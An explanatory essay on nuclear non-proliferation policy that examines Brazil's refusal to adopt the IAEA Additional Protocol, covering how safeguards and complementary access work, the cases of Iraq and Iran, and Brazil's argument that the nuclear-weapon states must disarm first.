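# Why Brazil and Egypt refuse the IAEA's Additional Protocol

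## The nuclear treaty bargain and what the Additional Protocol adds

The Additional Protocol is a voluntary agreement between a state and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna-based body that inspects civilian nuclear activities. A state with a protocol in force tells the IAEA more about its nuclear work and lets inspectors into more places than it otherwise would. The agency's Board of Governors approved the model text in May 1997, and most countries have since adopted it, but Brazil and Egypt have never signed.

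Brazil and Egypt have no nuclear weapons. Both belong to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and already accept IAEA inspection of the nuclear material they declare. Their governments argue that states which renounced nuclear weapons should not take on more duties while others escape theirs. Brazil mainly objects to the nuclear powers' failure to disarm, and Egypt to Israel's remaining outside the treaty. The strength of their argument depends partly on what states exchanged when they joined the NPT and on how much of that exchange is verified.

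### The exchange

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five parties that meet this definition are the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it later builds nuclear weapons. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, so the treaty's duties do not bind them.

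The non-nuclear-weapon states promise in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires them to accept safeguards, the accounting, monitoring and inspection the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. They get two things in return. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits parties to help one another use it. Article VI commits all parties, in practice above all the five with arsenals, to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline for a result and creates no body to check progress.

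| Article | Duty | Who owes it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Give nobody nuclear weapons or help in getting them | Nuclear-weapon states | No inspectorate |
| II | Make and acquire no nuclear weapons | Non-nuclear-weapon states | The IAEA, through Article III |
| III | Accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use | Non-nuclear-weapon states | The IAEA |
| III | Export nuclear material and equipment only under safeguards | All parties | The IAEA inspects the goods on arrival; no inspectorate polices the exporter |
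| IV | Cooperate in peaceful uses | All parties | No inspectorate |
| VI | Negotiate disarmament in good faith | All parties | Other governments, by debate |

So inspectors enforce one side's central promise, and diplomats discuss the other's. The discussion takes place at the review conference, the meeting normally held every five years at which the parties assess how the treaty is working. The agenda for the 2026 meeting, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints, puts Article VI before one committee and safeguards before another. The rules of procedure tell delegates to make every effort to reach consensus before they vote on anything of substance. A government that dislikes a finding about its own disarmament can therefore usually keep it out of the final text. (The United States and Russia have at times inspected each other's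 arsenals, but under bilateral treaties that gave third countries no right to look.)

Some of this imbalance has a practical reason. Inspectors can test a country's claim that it has no weapons programme, but the five recognised nuclear-weapon states make no such claim. This explains why Article II checks don't apply to them, but not why the NPT's drafters left out inspection of warhead dismantlement under Article VI, which governments could in principle have set up.

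### What comprehensive safeguards cover, and what Iraq hid

Each non-nuclear-weapon state must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, based on a model from the early 1970s called INFCIRC/153. The state keeps records of its nuclear material and reports them to the agency. Inspectors then visit declared facilities, count and weigh the material, compare the results with the records, and leave seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. The technical aim is to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" in good time. That is roughly the amount a first bomb might need, set at 8 kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

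An audit of this kind is good at catching theft from the declared stock but much weaker at detecting a second stock that the state has kept secret. The agreements have always legally required the IAEA to ensure that safeguards cover *all* of a state's nuclear material, including any it has not declared. But routine inspectors had access only to agreed points in declared facilities. To go anywhere else, the agency had to request a special inspection, which amounts to a public accusation. When it demanded one from North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

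Iraq had shown the weakness two years earlier. Its comprehensive safeguards agreement dated from 1972, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where the declared material was in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they found a large secret weapons programme that was pursuing uranium enrichment by several methods. Most of the programme had never been declared, so it did not appear in the accounts that inspectors had been checking. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that safeguards inspectors had no right to enter.

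Syria later did something similar. In September 2026 the *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) welcomed the IAEA's confirmation that the former Assad government had built an undeclared reactor at Deir Ezzor, a plant to make its fuel and a store to hold it. The Board had found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement in 2011. The cooperation of a new government settled the open questions fifteen years later.

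The IAEA responded to Iraq in two stages. It could introduce some stronger measures under its existing agreements, such as taking environmental samples at places inspectors already visited. Other measures, by the IAEA's own account, required new legal authority. To provide it, Committee 24, a committee of the Board, negotiated the model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, in 1996 and 1997. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) is a volume on the issues the committee disputed.

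### The model protocol, step by step

It begins with paper. Within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force the state sends the IAEA an expanded declaration, which it then updates every year. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement alone the declarations follow the nuclear material. The expanded declaration also covers much of what surrounds the material:

- research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, if the government funds, authorises or controls it;
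- a description and map of every building on a nuclear site, including the ones with no nuclear function;
- uranium mines and ore-processing plants, and stocks of uranium not yet pure enough for ordinary accounting;
- factories that make certain sensitive equipment, with the scale of their operations;
- exports of specially designed nuclear equipment, every quarter, and imports if the IAEA asks.

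The state must also describe its general ten-year plans for the fuel cycle once its government has approved them. According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), the equipment list for trade covers items for enrichment, reprocessing and reactors. The state need only make "every reasonable effort" to find out about and report private research into enrichment or reprocessing that does not involve the government.

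The second step is complementary access, the short-notice visits that let inspectors check the state's declaration in person. The rules depend on the type of location. On a nuclear site or at a mine, the IAEA may choose locations selectively to assure itself that nothing undeclared is there. At a declared factory or laboratory away from a nuclear site, it may visit only to resolve a question about the declaration or an inconsistency in it, and it normally has to give the state a chance to explain before requesting access. The agency can also name any other location in the country, but at first it may only take environmental samples there. If the state cannot let inspectors in, it has to try to satisfy them at a neighbouring location or by other means.

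The IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice. If inspectors are already on a nuclear site for another inspection and want to see one more building there, the minimum is two hours, or less in exceptional cases. Neither two hours nor 24 is long enough to strip out an enrichment hall, but 24 hours may be enough to empty a small laboratory, which is one reason inspectors take samples. The Protocol also forbids the IAEA to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so it does not provide for continuous inspection of a country's industry.

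Environmental sampling usually means wiping surfaces with a cotton cloth. Work with uranium sheds microscopic particles that cling to walls and ducts for years, and a laboratory can measure the proportion of uranium-235 in a single particle. A particle enriched well beyond anything the state has declared needs explaining. The protocol requires separate Board approval for sampling the air or water of a whole region to look for unknown sites.

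A state may ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, physical security or information that would help someone build a weapon. It might, for example, shroud a machine, switch off a screen or agree on a route through the building. These arrangements must still let the IAEA give credible assurance that the site holds no undeclared material or activities.

The Additional Protocol also broadens what the IAEA can conclude about a state each year. For a state with only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the agency can conclude only that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. If the state also has a protocol, the agency can conclude that *all* nuclear material did, once it has found no sign of diversion or of anything undeclared. It calls this the broader conclusion. Nobody can prove that a whole country has nothing undeclared, so the conclusion is a judgement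 from evidence, and the IAEA is slow to reach it. Morocco's protocol entered into force in 2011, but the IAEA first drew the broader conclusion there in 2024. In June 2026 the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) counted 75 states with the conclusion and 63 more that had both agreements in force but not yet the conclusion. The IAEA had again not drawn it for Ukraine, because the war keeps inspectors from some of the material Ukraine declared.

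The broader conclusion also affects how the agency allocates its effort. Its staff identify the routes by which each state could obtain weapons material, estimate how long each would take, from under two years to more than five, and set a detection goal for every route. According to the IAEA Director General's report *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), inspectors use complementary access for much of the field work on the steps a state would take in secret. By mid-2025 the agency had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states, all of which had the broader conclusion. The expected number of field visits stayed level or fell for almost all of them. The agency will apply the method to states without a protocol later. Experts from Brazil, which has no protocol, helped develop it.

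### A centrifuge workshop, without the protocol and with it

A workshop on an industrial estate can make rotor tubes, the fast-spinning cylinders in gas centrifuges, without ever holding any uranium. Centrifuges enrich uranium to a few per cent for power-station fuel or to around 90 per cent for weapons.

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement alone, the state need not declare the workshop, because it holds no nuclear material to account for, and routine inspectors have no right to enter. If the IAEA learns about the workshop from satellite images, trade records or another government's intelligence, it can ask for a voluntary visit or take the drastic step of requesting a special inspection. Meanwhile, the owner could make enough tubes for two plants, one declared and one hidden, and the accounts at the declared plant would still balance.

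Under the protocol, a state must declare the manufacture of rotor tubes and the assembly of centrifuges, and tell the IAEA the address and scale of production every year. If a workshop can make a thousand tubes a year and the declared enrichment plant has added two hundred machines, the agency asks where the rest went. If the answer does not satisfy it, inspectors can arrive on a day's notice, look around, take swipe samples, and go through the production and shipping records. The state can use managed access to hide the tubes' exact dimensions and the winding process, since the inspectors are checking how many tubes were made and where they went.

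A state can leave the workshop out of its declaration, but that would break a binding agreement, and a single photograph or invoice could expose the omission. Swipes are less help here, because a clean sample from a place that handles no uranium reveals very little. The list also has gaps, since it covers rotor tubes and finished centrifuges but not a factory that makes only bearings or end caps for the domestic market.

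Something very similar happened in Iran in 2003. Early that year, Iran admitted that the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran had made centrifuge components, but said that no nuclear material had ever been there. The IAEA asked to visit and take samples. Iran replied that it would be obliged to agree only if it had an Additional Protocol in force, and it did not. It let inspectors look around that spring and take samples in August, after it had refitted parts of the building. The samples still contained enriched uranium, and in October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas.

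Iran signed a protocol that December but never brought it into force. It applied the protocol voluntarily for some years, most recently from January 2016 until February 2021. In June 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a Washington research group, complained that the IAEA was reporting nothing on the condition of known centrifuge workshops, including Kalaye. One reason is that the IAEA (2025) halted all verification in Iran when Israel attacked the country's nuclear sites in June 2025. Another is that the agency had by then gone more than four years without the protocol's right to visit places that make centrifuges but hold no uranium.

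### Voluntary to sign, binding once in force

No treaty obliges a state to conclude an Additional Protocol. The IAEA's General Conference, in which all member states sit, affirms this in its yearly safeguards resolution. *Strengthening the effectiveness and improving the efficiency of Agency safeguards* (2024), the latest consulted here, says that concluding a protocol is each state's sovereign decision, that a protocol in force is a legal obligation, and that the Conference encourages states without one to conclude it. This wording has hardly changed in years. The resolutions also call a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol together the "enhanced verification standard", but only "for that State", meaning the state that has accepted both.

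The NPT's parties used nearly the same language in the Final Document of their 2010 review conference. The "sovereign decision" sentence is in the review of the treaty's operation, which the conference president issued as his own account of the debate. Every delegation, including Brazil's and Egypt's, agreed to the action plan that follows. Action 28 encourages all parties to bring additional protocols into force as soon as possible. Action 30 asks for wider safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states, and stresses that comprehensive safeguards and additional protocols should apply universally once nuclear weapons have been completely eliminated. Supporters of the protocol can cite Action 28, while a state that objects to unequal duties can point out that the only passage on universal application puts it after disarmament.

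The wording survived into the draft of the 2022 review conference, quoted by the disarmament information site Hiroshima for Peace, but the conference ended without adopting the draft. The disagreement since then has been over the word "standard". The European Union holds that the two agreements together are the current verification standard under the NPT, and that the IAEA cannot give assurance about undeclared activities without protocols. Brazil opposes treating a voluntary measure as the standard. Brazil has the stronger legal argument, because Article III requires an agreement with the IAEA but does not mention a protocol, which was drafted three decades later, and every text that all parties have accepted only encourages states to adopt one. The European Union is plainly right about what inspectors can find out, as the workshop shows. Much of the quarrel comes from each side answering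 the other's legal point with a technical one, or the reverse.

### The nuclear-weapon states' own protocols

All five nuclear-weapon states have Additional Protocols, and diplomats often cite this as evidence that the burden is shared, but the terms differ. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* states in its foreword that a protocol for a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement "shall contain all of the measures" in the text. It lets each nuclear-weapon state choose the measures that it thinks could contribute to non-proliferation or to efficiency when applied on its own territory, and the IAEA negotiates a protocol from those.

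The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) lists the protocols of all five nuclear-weapon states as additions to "voluntary offer" agreements, under which these states open civilian facilities of their own choosing. China's protocol entered into force in 2002, France's in 2004, Russia's in 2007 and the United States' in 2009. The United Kingdom's current protocol took effect at the end of 2020, replacing arrangements made through the European Union. These states report mainly on their dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states, such as exports and joint research, so that the IAEA can check a shipment from France, for example, against what the buyer has declared. The Chinese and Russian protocols do not provide for complementary access. India also has a narrow protocol, attached to an agreement that covers only the facilities India has listed.

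The United States went furthest. It accepted the whole model text but added a national security exclusion, under which the protocol does not apply wherever it would give the IAEA access to activities of direct national security significance, or to places and information connected with them. The US government alone decides what the exclusion covers. Even for an ordinary commercial site, the IAEA notifies the government at least 24 hours before inspectors arrive. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, Commerce Department officials can use that time to help the site's owner identify any export-controlled technology or national security information there.

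The US exclusion is defensible in itself. Inspectors cannot certify the absence of a weapons programme in a country that has one, and the exclusion keeps bomb designs away from international staff, which the NPT arguably requires. But it means the name "Additional Protocol" covers two kinds of agreement. Brazil or Egypt would have to accept every measure in the model and could protect sensitive information only through managed access, while the United States can invoke the exclusion to refuse access altogether.

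### Who has a protocol and who does not

As of 30 June 2025, the date of the IAEA's latest full count, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force. Of these, 138 also had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and the other six were the five nuclear-weapon states and India. Another 47 states had a safeguards agreement of some kind but no protocol in force. Guinea and Somalia brought their protocols into force in 2026.

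Most of the holdouts have little or nothing to inspect. The important ones are the few that have reactors or enrichment plants, or serious plans to build them. Their statuses below come from the IAEA's list for the end of 2024. Other states have brought a protocol into force since then, but none of these has.

| State | Additional Protocol | Nuclear activities |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Never signed | Uranium enrichment, two power reactors |
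| Argentina | Never signed | Three power reactors, small-scale enrichment |
| Egypt | Never signed | Two research reactors, four power reactors under construction |
| Saudi Arabia | Never signed | A first research reactor, plans for power reactors |
| Syria | Never signed | A small research reactor; the earlier undeclared programme |
| Iran | Signed 2003, never in force, not applied since February 2021 | Uranium enrichment programme, one power reactor |
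| Belarus | Signed 2005, not in force | Two power reactors |
| Algeria | Signed 2018, not in force | Two research reactors |

Israel and Pakistan, both outside the NPT and both nuclear-armed, have no protocol either. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2009.

States without a protocol in force have different reasons, so its absence is poor evidence of bad intent. Belarus signed one two decades ago but has not yet brought it into force. Saudi Arabia is negotiating its terms with a supplier, the United States. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, their proposed nuclear deal would allow inspections on as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites. That would exclude the undeclared sites the protocol was written to reach. Argentina's position is tied to Brazil's. The two countries inspect each other through a joint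 agency, ABACC, founded in 1991, and share a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, the Quadripartite Agreement, in force since March 1994. The IAEA's *Country Factsheets* (2026) still list no protocol for Brazil alongside that agreement.

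## Brazil's stated reason: no new duties without disarmament

Brazil at first left open whether it would sign the protocol. In April 2004 it kept IAEA inspectors from seeing all the components of a new enrichment plant, and the dispute drew attention to the fact that it had not signed. On 14 May Roberto Abdenur, who had just become Brazil's ambassador in Washington after two years as its representative at the IAEA, tried to calm the dispute at the Woodrow Wilson Center, a research institute there. According to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil May Permit Broader Inspections* (2004), he said Brazil had never ruled out signing and was studying the text carefully. In that account he did not ask anyone to disarm first, but he wanted other governments to acknowledge that Brazil was in a "special situation" as a country that had ended its own weapons programme. He thought the protocol was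 good but unsuitable as a single model for everyone, and he disagreed with the United States and others who wanted to make it universal.

### From "studying the text" to "not until"

That demand came in December 2008, when President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva approved by decree the *National Strategy of Defense* (2008) of Brazil's Ministry of Defense. Its nuclear passage appears among plans for reactors, uranium mines and a nuclear-powered submarine. The ministry argued that Brazil had given up every non-peaceful use of nuclear power on several premises, most importantly that the nuclear-weapon states would progressively disarm. It therefore set a disarmament condition, under which Brazil would accept no additions to the NPT that extended its restrictions until those states had advanced in their own disarmament.

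Strictly, the Additional Protocol adds to a safeguards agreement, not to the NPT, so a lawyer could have argued that the 2008 sentence did not cover it. Diehl and Fujii, in *Brazil's New National Defense Strategy Calls for Strategic Nuclear Developments*, read the sentence as enshrining the decision not to sign. Brazil later confirmed that reading in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), its report to that year's review conference. The report restated the sentence as one about "increased safeguards commitments", which Brazil would accept only after the nuclear-weapon states had advanced in disarmament.

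The same paragraph of the 2015 report gives two other reasons. The government presented its condition that others disarm first as the product of an "impeccable track record" under the inspections Brazil already accepted. It also welcomed the 2010 review conference's confirmation that adopting a protocol is a sovereign decision, and it asked the IAEA to keep legal obligations separate from voluntary commitments. These two reasons don't depend on each other or on the demand for disarmament. If Brazil's current inspections are sufficient, for example, it would not need a protocol even in a world without nuclear weapons.

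The 2012 edition of the *Estratégia Nacional de Defesa* kept the refusal but made its condition stricter, requiring the nuclear powers to advance "de forma significativa" (significantly) toward disarmament. The current edition, the Ministry of Defense's *Política Nacional de Defesa e Estratégia Nacional de Defesa* (2025), drops both the refusal and the premise behind it. Lula approved it on 18 November 2025 with a decree that also revoked his own 2008 decree. The new edition still supports the total elimination of nuclear weapons, but it describes Brazil as one of the most active countries in the cause of non-proliferation, whereas the 2008 strategy called Brazil unsurpassed in the cause of disarmament.

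The refusal was removed from the strategy's nuclear passage first, by 2016 and under another president, while the premise remained. These deletions may mean little, since diplomats, not the defence ministry, speak for Brazil at treaty meetings, and the diplomats did not drop the subject. On 5 May 2026, less than six months after the decree, Brazil (2026) told the review conference in New York that states cannot meaningfully pursue non-proliferation in isolation from the nuclear-weapon states' duty to disarm.

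Yet the May statement doesn't explicitly make disarmament a condition for accepting the protocol either. Where it addresses the protocol directly, it relies on law and on existing inspections. Brazil argues that comprehensive safeguards agreements are the standard Article III requires, that protocols are voluntary, and that nobody may make them a condition for exercising treaty rights. It adds that any effort to strengthen safeguards should take account of arrangements that already give credible assurance. Brazil also raises a newer concern, that governments would gravely weaken the logic of verification if they came to treat nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards as legitimate targets for armed attack.

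Brazil's emphasis has therefore moved from its own special case in 2004 to disarmament in 2008, and since then partly to the protocol's voluntary nature and existing inspections. It would be rash to read the 2026 wording as a step towards signing, because a state that considers its present inspections sufficient has a reason to refuse even if the nuclear powers disarm.

### The argument in four steps

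Brazilian officials have not set out the disarmament condition as a formal argument, but their texts supply the parts:

1. The NPT is an exchange, in which most states gave up nuclear weapons and the five that had them promised to negotiate them away.
2. The five have not kept their promise.
3. The Additional Protocol is a new duty, beyond those Brazil accepted when it joined the treaty.
4. A party that has kept its side of an exchange owes nothing more until the other party keeps its own.

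It would follow that Brazil is entitled to decline the protocol until the five nuclear-weapon states disarm further. But most of the protocol's supporters are arguing about whether signing would be wise, and Brazil's right to decline doesn't settle that question.

### Whether the treaty is an exchange

The idea of an exchange is older than the treaty. *The role of Brazil in multilateral disarmament efforts* (Duarte, 2017) traces it to a 1965 UN General Assembly resolution that called for a treaty with "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations". Duarte, a Brazilian diplomat, presided over the 2005 review conference. Brazil and seven other countries outside the two Cold War alliances sat on the committee that discussed the drafts, and they pressed for a firmer duty to disarm. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted only some of their changes. When the committee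 could not agree, the two superpowers sent the text to the General Assembly on their own authority.

Brazil then stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for thirty years. When its Congress approved accession in 1998, it recorded its understanding that effective measures would follow to end the arms race and eliminate nuclear weapons.

The main objection to Brazil's argument comes from this same history. Brazil asked for stronger terms in the 1960s, did not get them, and joined anyway. Article VI obliges the parties to negotiate in good faith, but nothing in the treaty makes the safeguards duty in Article III depend on the result. An understanding that one country's legislature attaches to its own approval does not bind other countries. Disarmament was also not Brazil's only reason for joining. Duarte mentions the fear of isolation once nearly everyone else had joined, and growing obstacles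 to buying industrial materials. Brazil's promise not to build the bomb is also not only a concession to Washington or Moscow, because Brazil and Argentina protect each other by keeping that promise, whatever the five nuclear-weapon states do.

Brazil's best reply is that the parties exchanged commitments again after 1968. In 1995, when they had to decide whether to extend the treaty, the nuclear-weapon states obtained an indefinite extension alongside a stronger review process and a set of agreed principles. In 2000 the five nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals completely. Brazil told the 2015 conference that the results of 1995 were among its reasons for joining, and cited the International Court of Justice, which in 1996 recognised the pursuit of disarmament negotiations as an obligation. Governments did exchange commitments under the NPT,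 and the later exchanges are better documented than the first, although the treaty does not closely resemble a commercial contract in which each obligation falls due in return for another.

### What the nuclear-weapon states have done

Public estimates put the world's nuclear weapons at roughly 70,000 in 1986, the Cold War peak, and at about 12,000 now. The United States and Russia own nearly nine-tenths of today's weapons. The fall of more than four-fifths is the strongest evidence against Brazil's charge, and Article VI has worked rather well if judged by those totals alone.

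Brazil said in 2015 that more than 16,000 nuclear weapons remained and that the nuclear-weapon states still built their defence strategies around them, which it called a "clear compliance deficit". It did not consider smaller stockpiles to be disarmament as long as governments treated the weapons as strategic assets and kept improving them. In another report to the same conference, Brazil (2015) said the treaty had produced good results on non-proliferation but that much remained to be done on disarmament.

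Events since then have strengthened Brazil's side of this argument. The world's total number of nuclear warheads has fallen by about a quarter since 2015, but mainly because the United States and Russia kept dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available to armed forces, more than 9,000, has begun to rise. China's arsenal has roughly doubled since 2020, to about 600.

The legal limits on US and Russian strategic warheads have also ended. The New START treaty, in force from February 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and let each inspect the other's bases. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

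The specific pledges of 2000 and 2010 are a fairer test of disarmament than warhead totals, because the five nuclear-weapon states agreed to them by consensus. Brazil, Egypt and five other partners had worked closely on the thirteen disarmament steps of 2000.

| Pledge | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bring the treaty banning nuclear tests into force early (2000, repeated in 2010) | Not in force; Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
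| Conclude within five years a treaty ending production of material for weapons (2000) | Negotiations have not begun |
| Bring the US-Russian START II reductions into force and preserve the treaty limiting missile defences (2000) | START II never took effect; the United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002 |
| Complete a scheme for the IAEA to verify material taken out of US and Russian weapons (2000) | The three parties ended the work in 2002 and never applied it |
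| Give nuclear weapons a smaller role in security policies (2000, repeated in 2010) | Russia widened its stated conditions for nuclear use in 2024 |
| Report to the other parties on disarmament steps (2010) | All five reported in 2014 |

The pledge to report is the one the five nuclear-weapon states most clearly kept, and Brazil acknowledged in 2015 that they had become more open about their arsenals. It added that openness was a means to disarmament, not a substitute for it. The verification scheme matters particularly here because it would have had IAEA inspectors check the nuclear-weapon states' side of the treaty. It was abandoned even though the material it covered was already surplus.

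Some governments with nuclear weapons defend this record by arguing that disarmament has to wait for a safer world. Brazil believes that only decisive disarmament can make the world safer. Both claims are hard to prove, but Article VI contains no clause that suspends the duty to negotiate when security is poor. Duarte recounts that all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away when most UN members opened talks in March 2017 on a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. Opponents called the project premature and potentially harmful to the NPT. They were entitled to dislike that treaty, but it is hard to name other disarmament negotiations they pursued instead.

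The latest review conference ended on 22 May 2026 with no agreed document, the third in a row without one. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) attributes the final collapse to divisions over Iran, so it was not simply one more failure to disarm. The dispute was over one bracketed paragraph, which included a line that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The US delegate complained that his government had been ready to accept the last draft and that Iran had held the others hostage. Iran's delegate accused the United States, Britain and France of violating their own duty to disarm.

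The conference's drafts are better evidence than its collapse. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, produced four versions, and the passages on disarmament shrank. The last version still mentioned Article VI and the test-ban treaty, but it no longer described disarmament as urgent, criticised the modernisation and expansion of arsenals, or called for a successor to New START. It also dropped the principle that extending the NPT indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely, a point Brazil had made twice in its 2015 report. The United Nations does not identify who asked for each cut. But even if the conference had adopted the last draft, it would have promised less on disarmament than the conferences of 2000 and 2010 did.

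Afterwards Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, told reporters that the nuclear-weapon states were wrong to assume others would uphold non-proliferation duties while they neglected disarmament. Brazil makes a similar argument. The charge that the five have not kept their promises is much harder to dispute now than in 2008, when arsenals were still shrinking fast and New START was on the way.

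### How much disarmament would be enough

Brazil has never named a number of warheads, a treaty or a date that would lead it to sign the Additional Protocol, and its descriptions of how much disarmament it requires vary a great deal. The condition is therefore not useful in a negotiation, because the other side cannot tell when it has met it.

The 2008 strategy required only that the nuclear-weapon states "advance". New START arguably met that condition when it took effect in 2011, since it lowered the ceiling on deployed strategic warheads and restored inspections. Brazil still did not sign the Additional Protocol, and the next edition of the strategy required a *significant* advance. Whatever the drafters intended, the new wording made the condition stricter after the other side had taken a step.

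Argüello, in *Brazilian Responses to the 2010 US Nuclear Posture Review* (2011), described the demand as one for "much deeper, though unspecified" steps towards complete disarmament. She also recorded a far stricter version from the Brazilian ambassador Luiz Filipe de Macedo Soares, who argued at a seminar in Buenos Aires in November 2010 that the protocol should become general only once nuclear disarmament is achieved. He was following the 2010 review conference, which also put universal application after the elimination of nuclear weapons. Within a few years of each other, Brazilian officials have used two very different conditions, some progress towards disarmament and the complete elimination of nuclear weapons.

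Brazil's 2015 report takes a position in between. Brazil urged the five nuclear-weapon states to commit to a time frame for eliminating their arsenals, and called for urgent negotiations on a comprehensive treaty to ban and destroy all nuclear weapons. A government could check whether either had happened, but Brazil did not promise to sign a protocol in return. Elsewhere in the report it used softer wording, saying that states should *consider* any new commitment in light of how the whole Non-Proliferation Treaty is working.

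Brazil benefits from not specifying how much disarmament would be enough. Naming an amount would commit it to signing if that amount were met, and might look to other states like an offer to trade away a principle. But without a specific demand, the nuclear-weapon states have no reason to think that any particular cut would win Brazil's signature, so the condition gives them almost no incentive to disarm. As it stands, the condition works better as a protest and a defence against pressure than as a bargaining offer.

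### A new duty or a check on an old one

The most common objection to Brazil's position is that the protocol only verifies an existing promise, so a state that means to keep the promise gives up nothing. Brazil has already promised not to make nuclear weapons, and its safeguards agreement already covers all its nuclear material, including any it might fail to declare. The protocol does not forbid any activity that was lawful before.

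Brazil is correct that the protocol would create new obligations. It would leave Brazil's promise unchanged but add declarations, visits and deadlines, all binding once in force. Similarly, a taxpayer who agrees to let auditors read his bank statements owes the same tax as before, but he has taken on a new audit. He may have honest reasons to dislike it, such as wanting to keep his clients' names private. An honest state could also have reasons to object, such as reluctance to expose naval technology.

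Brazil overstates its case in two further arguments. In 2015 it described such commitments as "geared to imposing new restrictions" on states without nuclear weapons, which fits an export ban or a limit on enrichment much better than a duty to disclose. Argüello reports a more technical argument from Macedo Soares, that only a multilateral treaty can become universal, and a protocol is an agreement between the IAEA and one state. Partly for this reason, Brazil abstained in 2010 on a Japanese resolution in the General Assembly that proposed universal adoption. But the same objection would apply to most comprehensive safeguards agreements, which are also between the IAEA and one state, even though the NPT requires such agreements of every non-nuclear-weapon state.

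### What a state owes after keeping its promise

Brazil applies reciprocity in about its mildest form. It still accepts every inspection it has agreed to and refuses only the extra duties of the Additional Protocol. The law of treaties allows a party, in some circumstances, to suspend its own duties when another party commits a serious breach, but Brazil does not claim that right.

One problem with Brazil's position is that if its refusal leaves doubt about its nuclear work, Argentina and its other neighbours have to live with that doubt, though they have no arsenals to give up. Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and Sweden drafted proposals together at the 2000 review conference as the New Agenda Coalition. All seven have demanded faster disarmament, and all but Brazil and Egypt have brought protocols into force. So believing that the nuclear-weapon states have broken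 their promise to disarm does not by itself lead a government to refuse the protocol.

Brazil would say that the whole system's survival is at risk, and that when non-nuclear-weapon states keep accepting new duties, nuclear-weapon states conclude that they can delay disarmament without consequence. That fear is reasonable, but the refusal of two states out of nearly two hundred is unlikely to change that conclusion.

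The argument is also circular. Brazil claims it owes nothing more because it has kept its side of the treaty, but the protocol is the main instrument for confirming that a state has done so. Brazil answers that the inspectors already in the country have confirmed its compliance.

### What ABACC can confirm

Those inspectors come from two agencies, ABACC and the IAEA. ABACC grew out of improving relations between Brazil and Argentina in the 1980s. After the two countries settled a dispute over rivers that flow from Brazil into Argentina, their civilian presidents, José Sarney and Raúl Alfonsín, opened nuclear sites to visits from the other side. Today each country's inspectors examine the other's facilities and check the material against a common system of accounts. Under the Quadripartite Agreement, the IAEA also inspects and draws its own conclusions.

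According to ABACC's *General Statement* (2025), the agency has carried out more than 3,600 inspections in the two countries, over 350 of them unannounced, and has three or four inspectors in the field on an average day. In 2015 Brazil counted 25 nuclear facilities under both agencies' safeguards and about 60 inspections a year. The facilities included an enrichment laboratory and a pilot enrichment plant on military sites, which many governments would be reluctant to open to a neighbour.

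The argument that this is enough rests on who inspects as well as how often. Argentina has its own enrichment technology, so its experts know what to look for, and it would be the first country to suffer from a Brazilian bomb. An inspector with both the skill and the motive to find cheating may be worth several who have only the skill. Few countries accept such scrutiny from a former rival.

Brazil told the 2026 conference that the IAEA had consistently found no diversion of declared nuclear material. It quoted the finding accurately, but without a protocol the IAEA cannot draw the broader conclusion that covers all of Brazil's nuclear material. ABACC also inspects the declared material, which makes diverting that material even harder but does not lead either agency to an undeclared building. Diehl and Fujii note that the protocol would open places not directly connected with nuclear material,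 which the Quadripartite Agreement does not do. A rotor workshop without uranium, for example, would fall outside both agencies' routine inspections.

Brazil's own past shows both why this matters and what is good about the arrangement with Argentina. In 1987 Sarney revealed that a "parallel" programme run by the armed forces had mastered enrichment with centrifuges. Brazil had broken no promise, since it had not yet joined the NPT. According to Duarte, the two governments told each other about such achievements before announcing them publicly. Such notice is a source of confidence for Argentina, and some of that confidence may survive in today's contacts between the two countries' scientists and officials.

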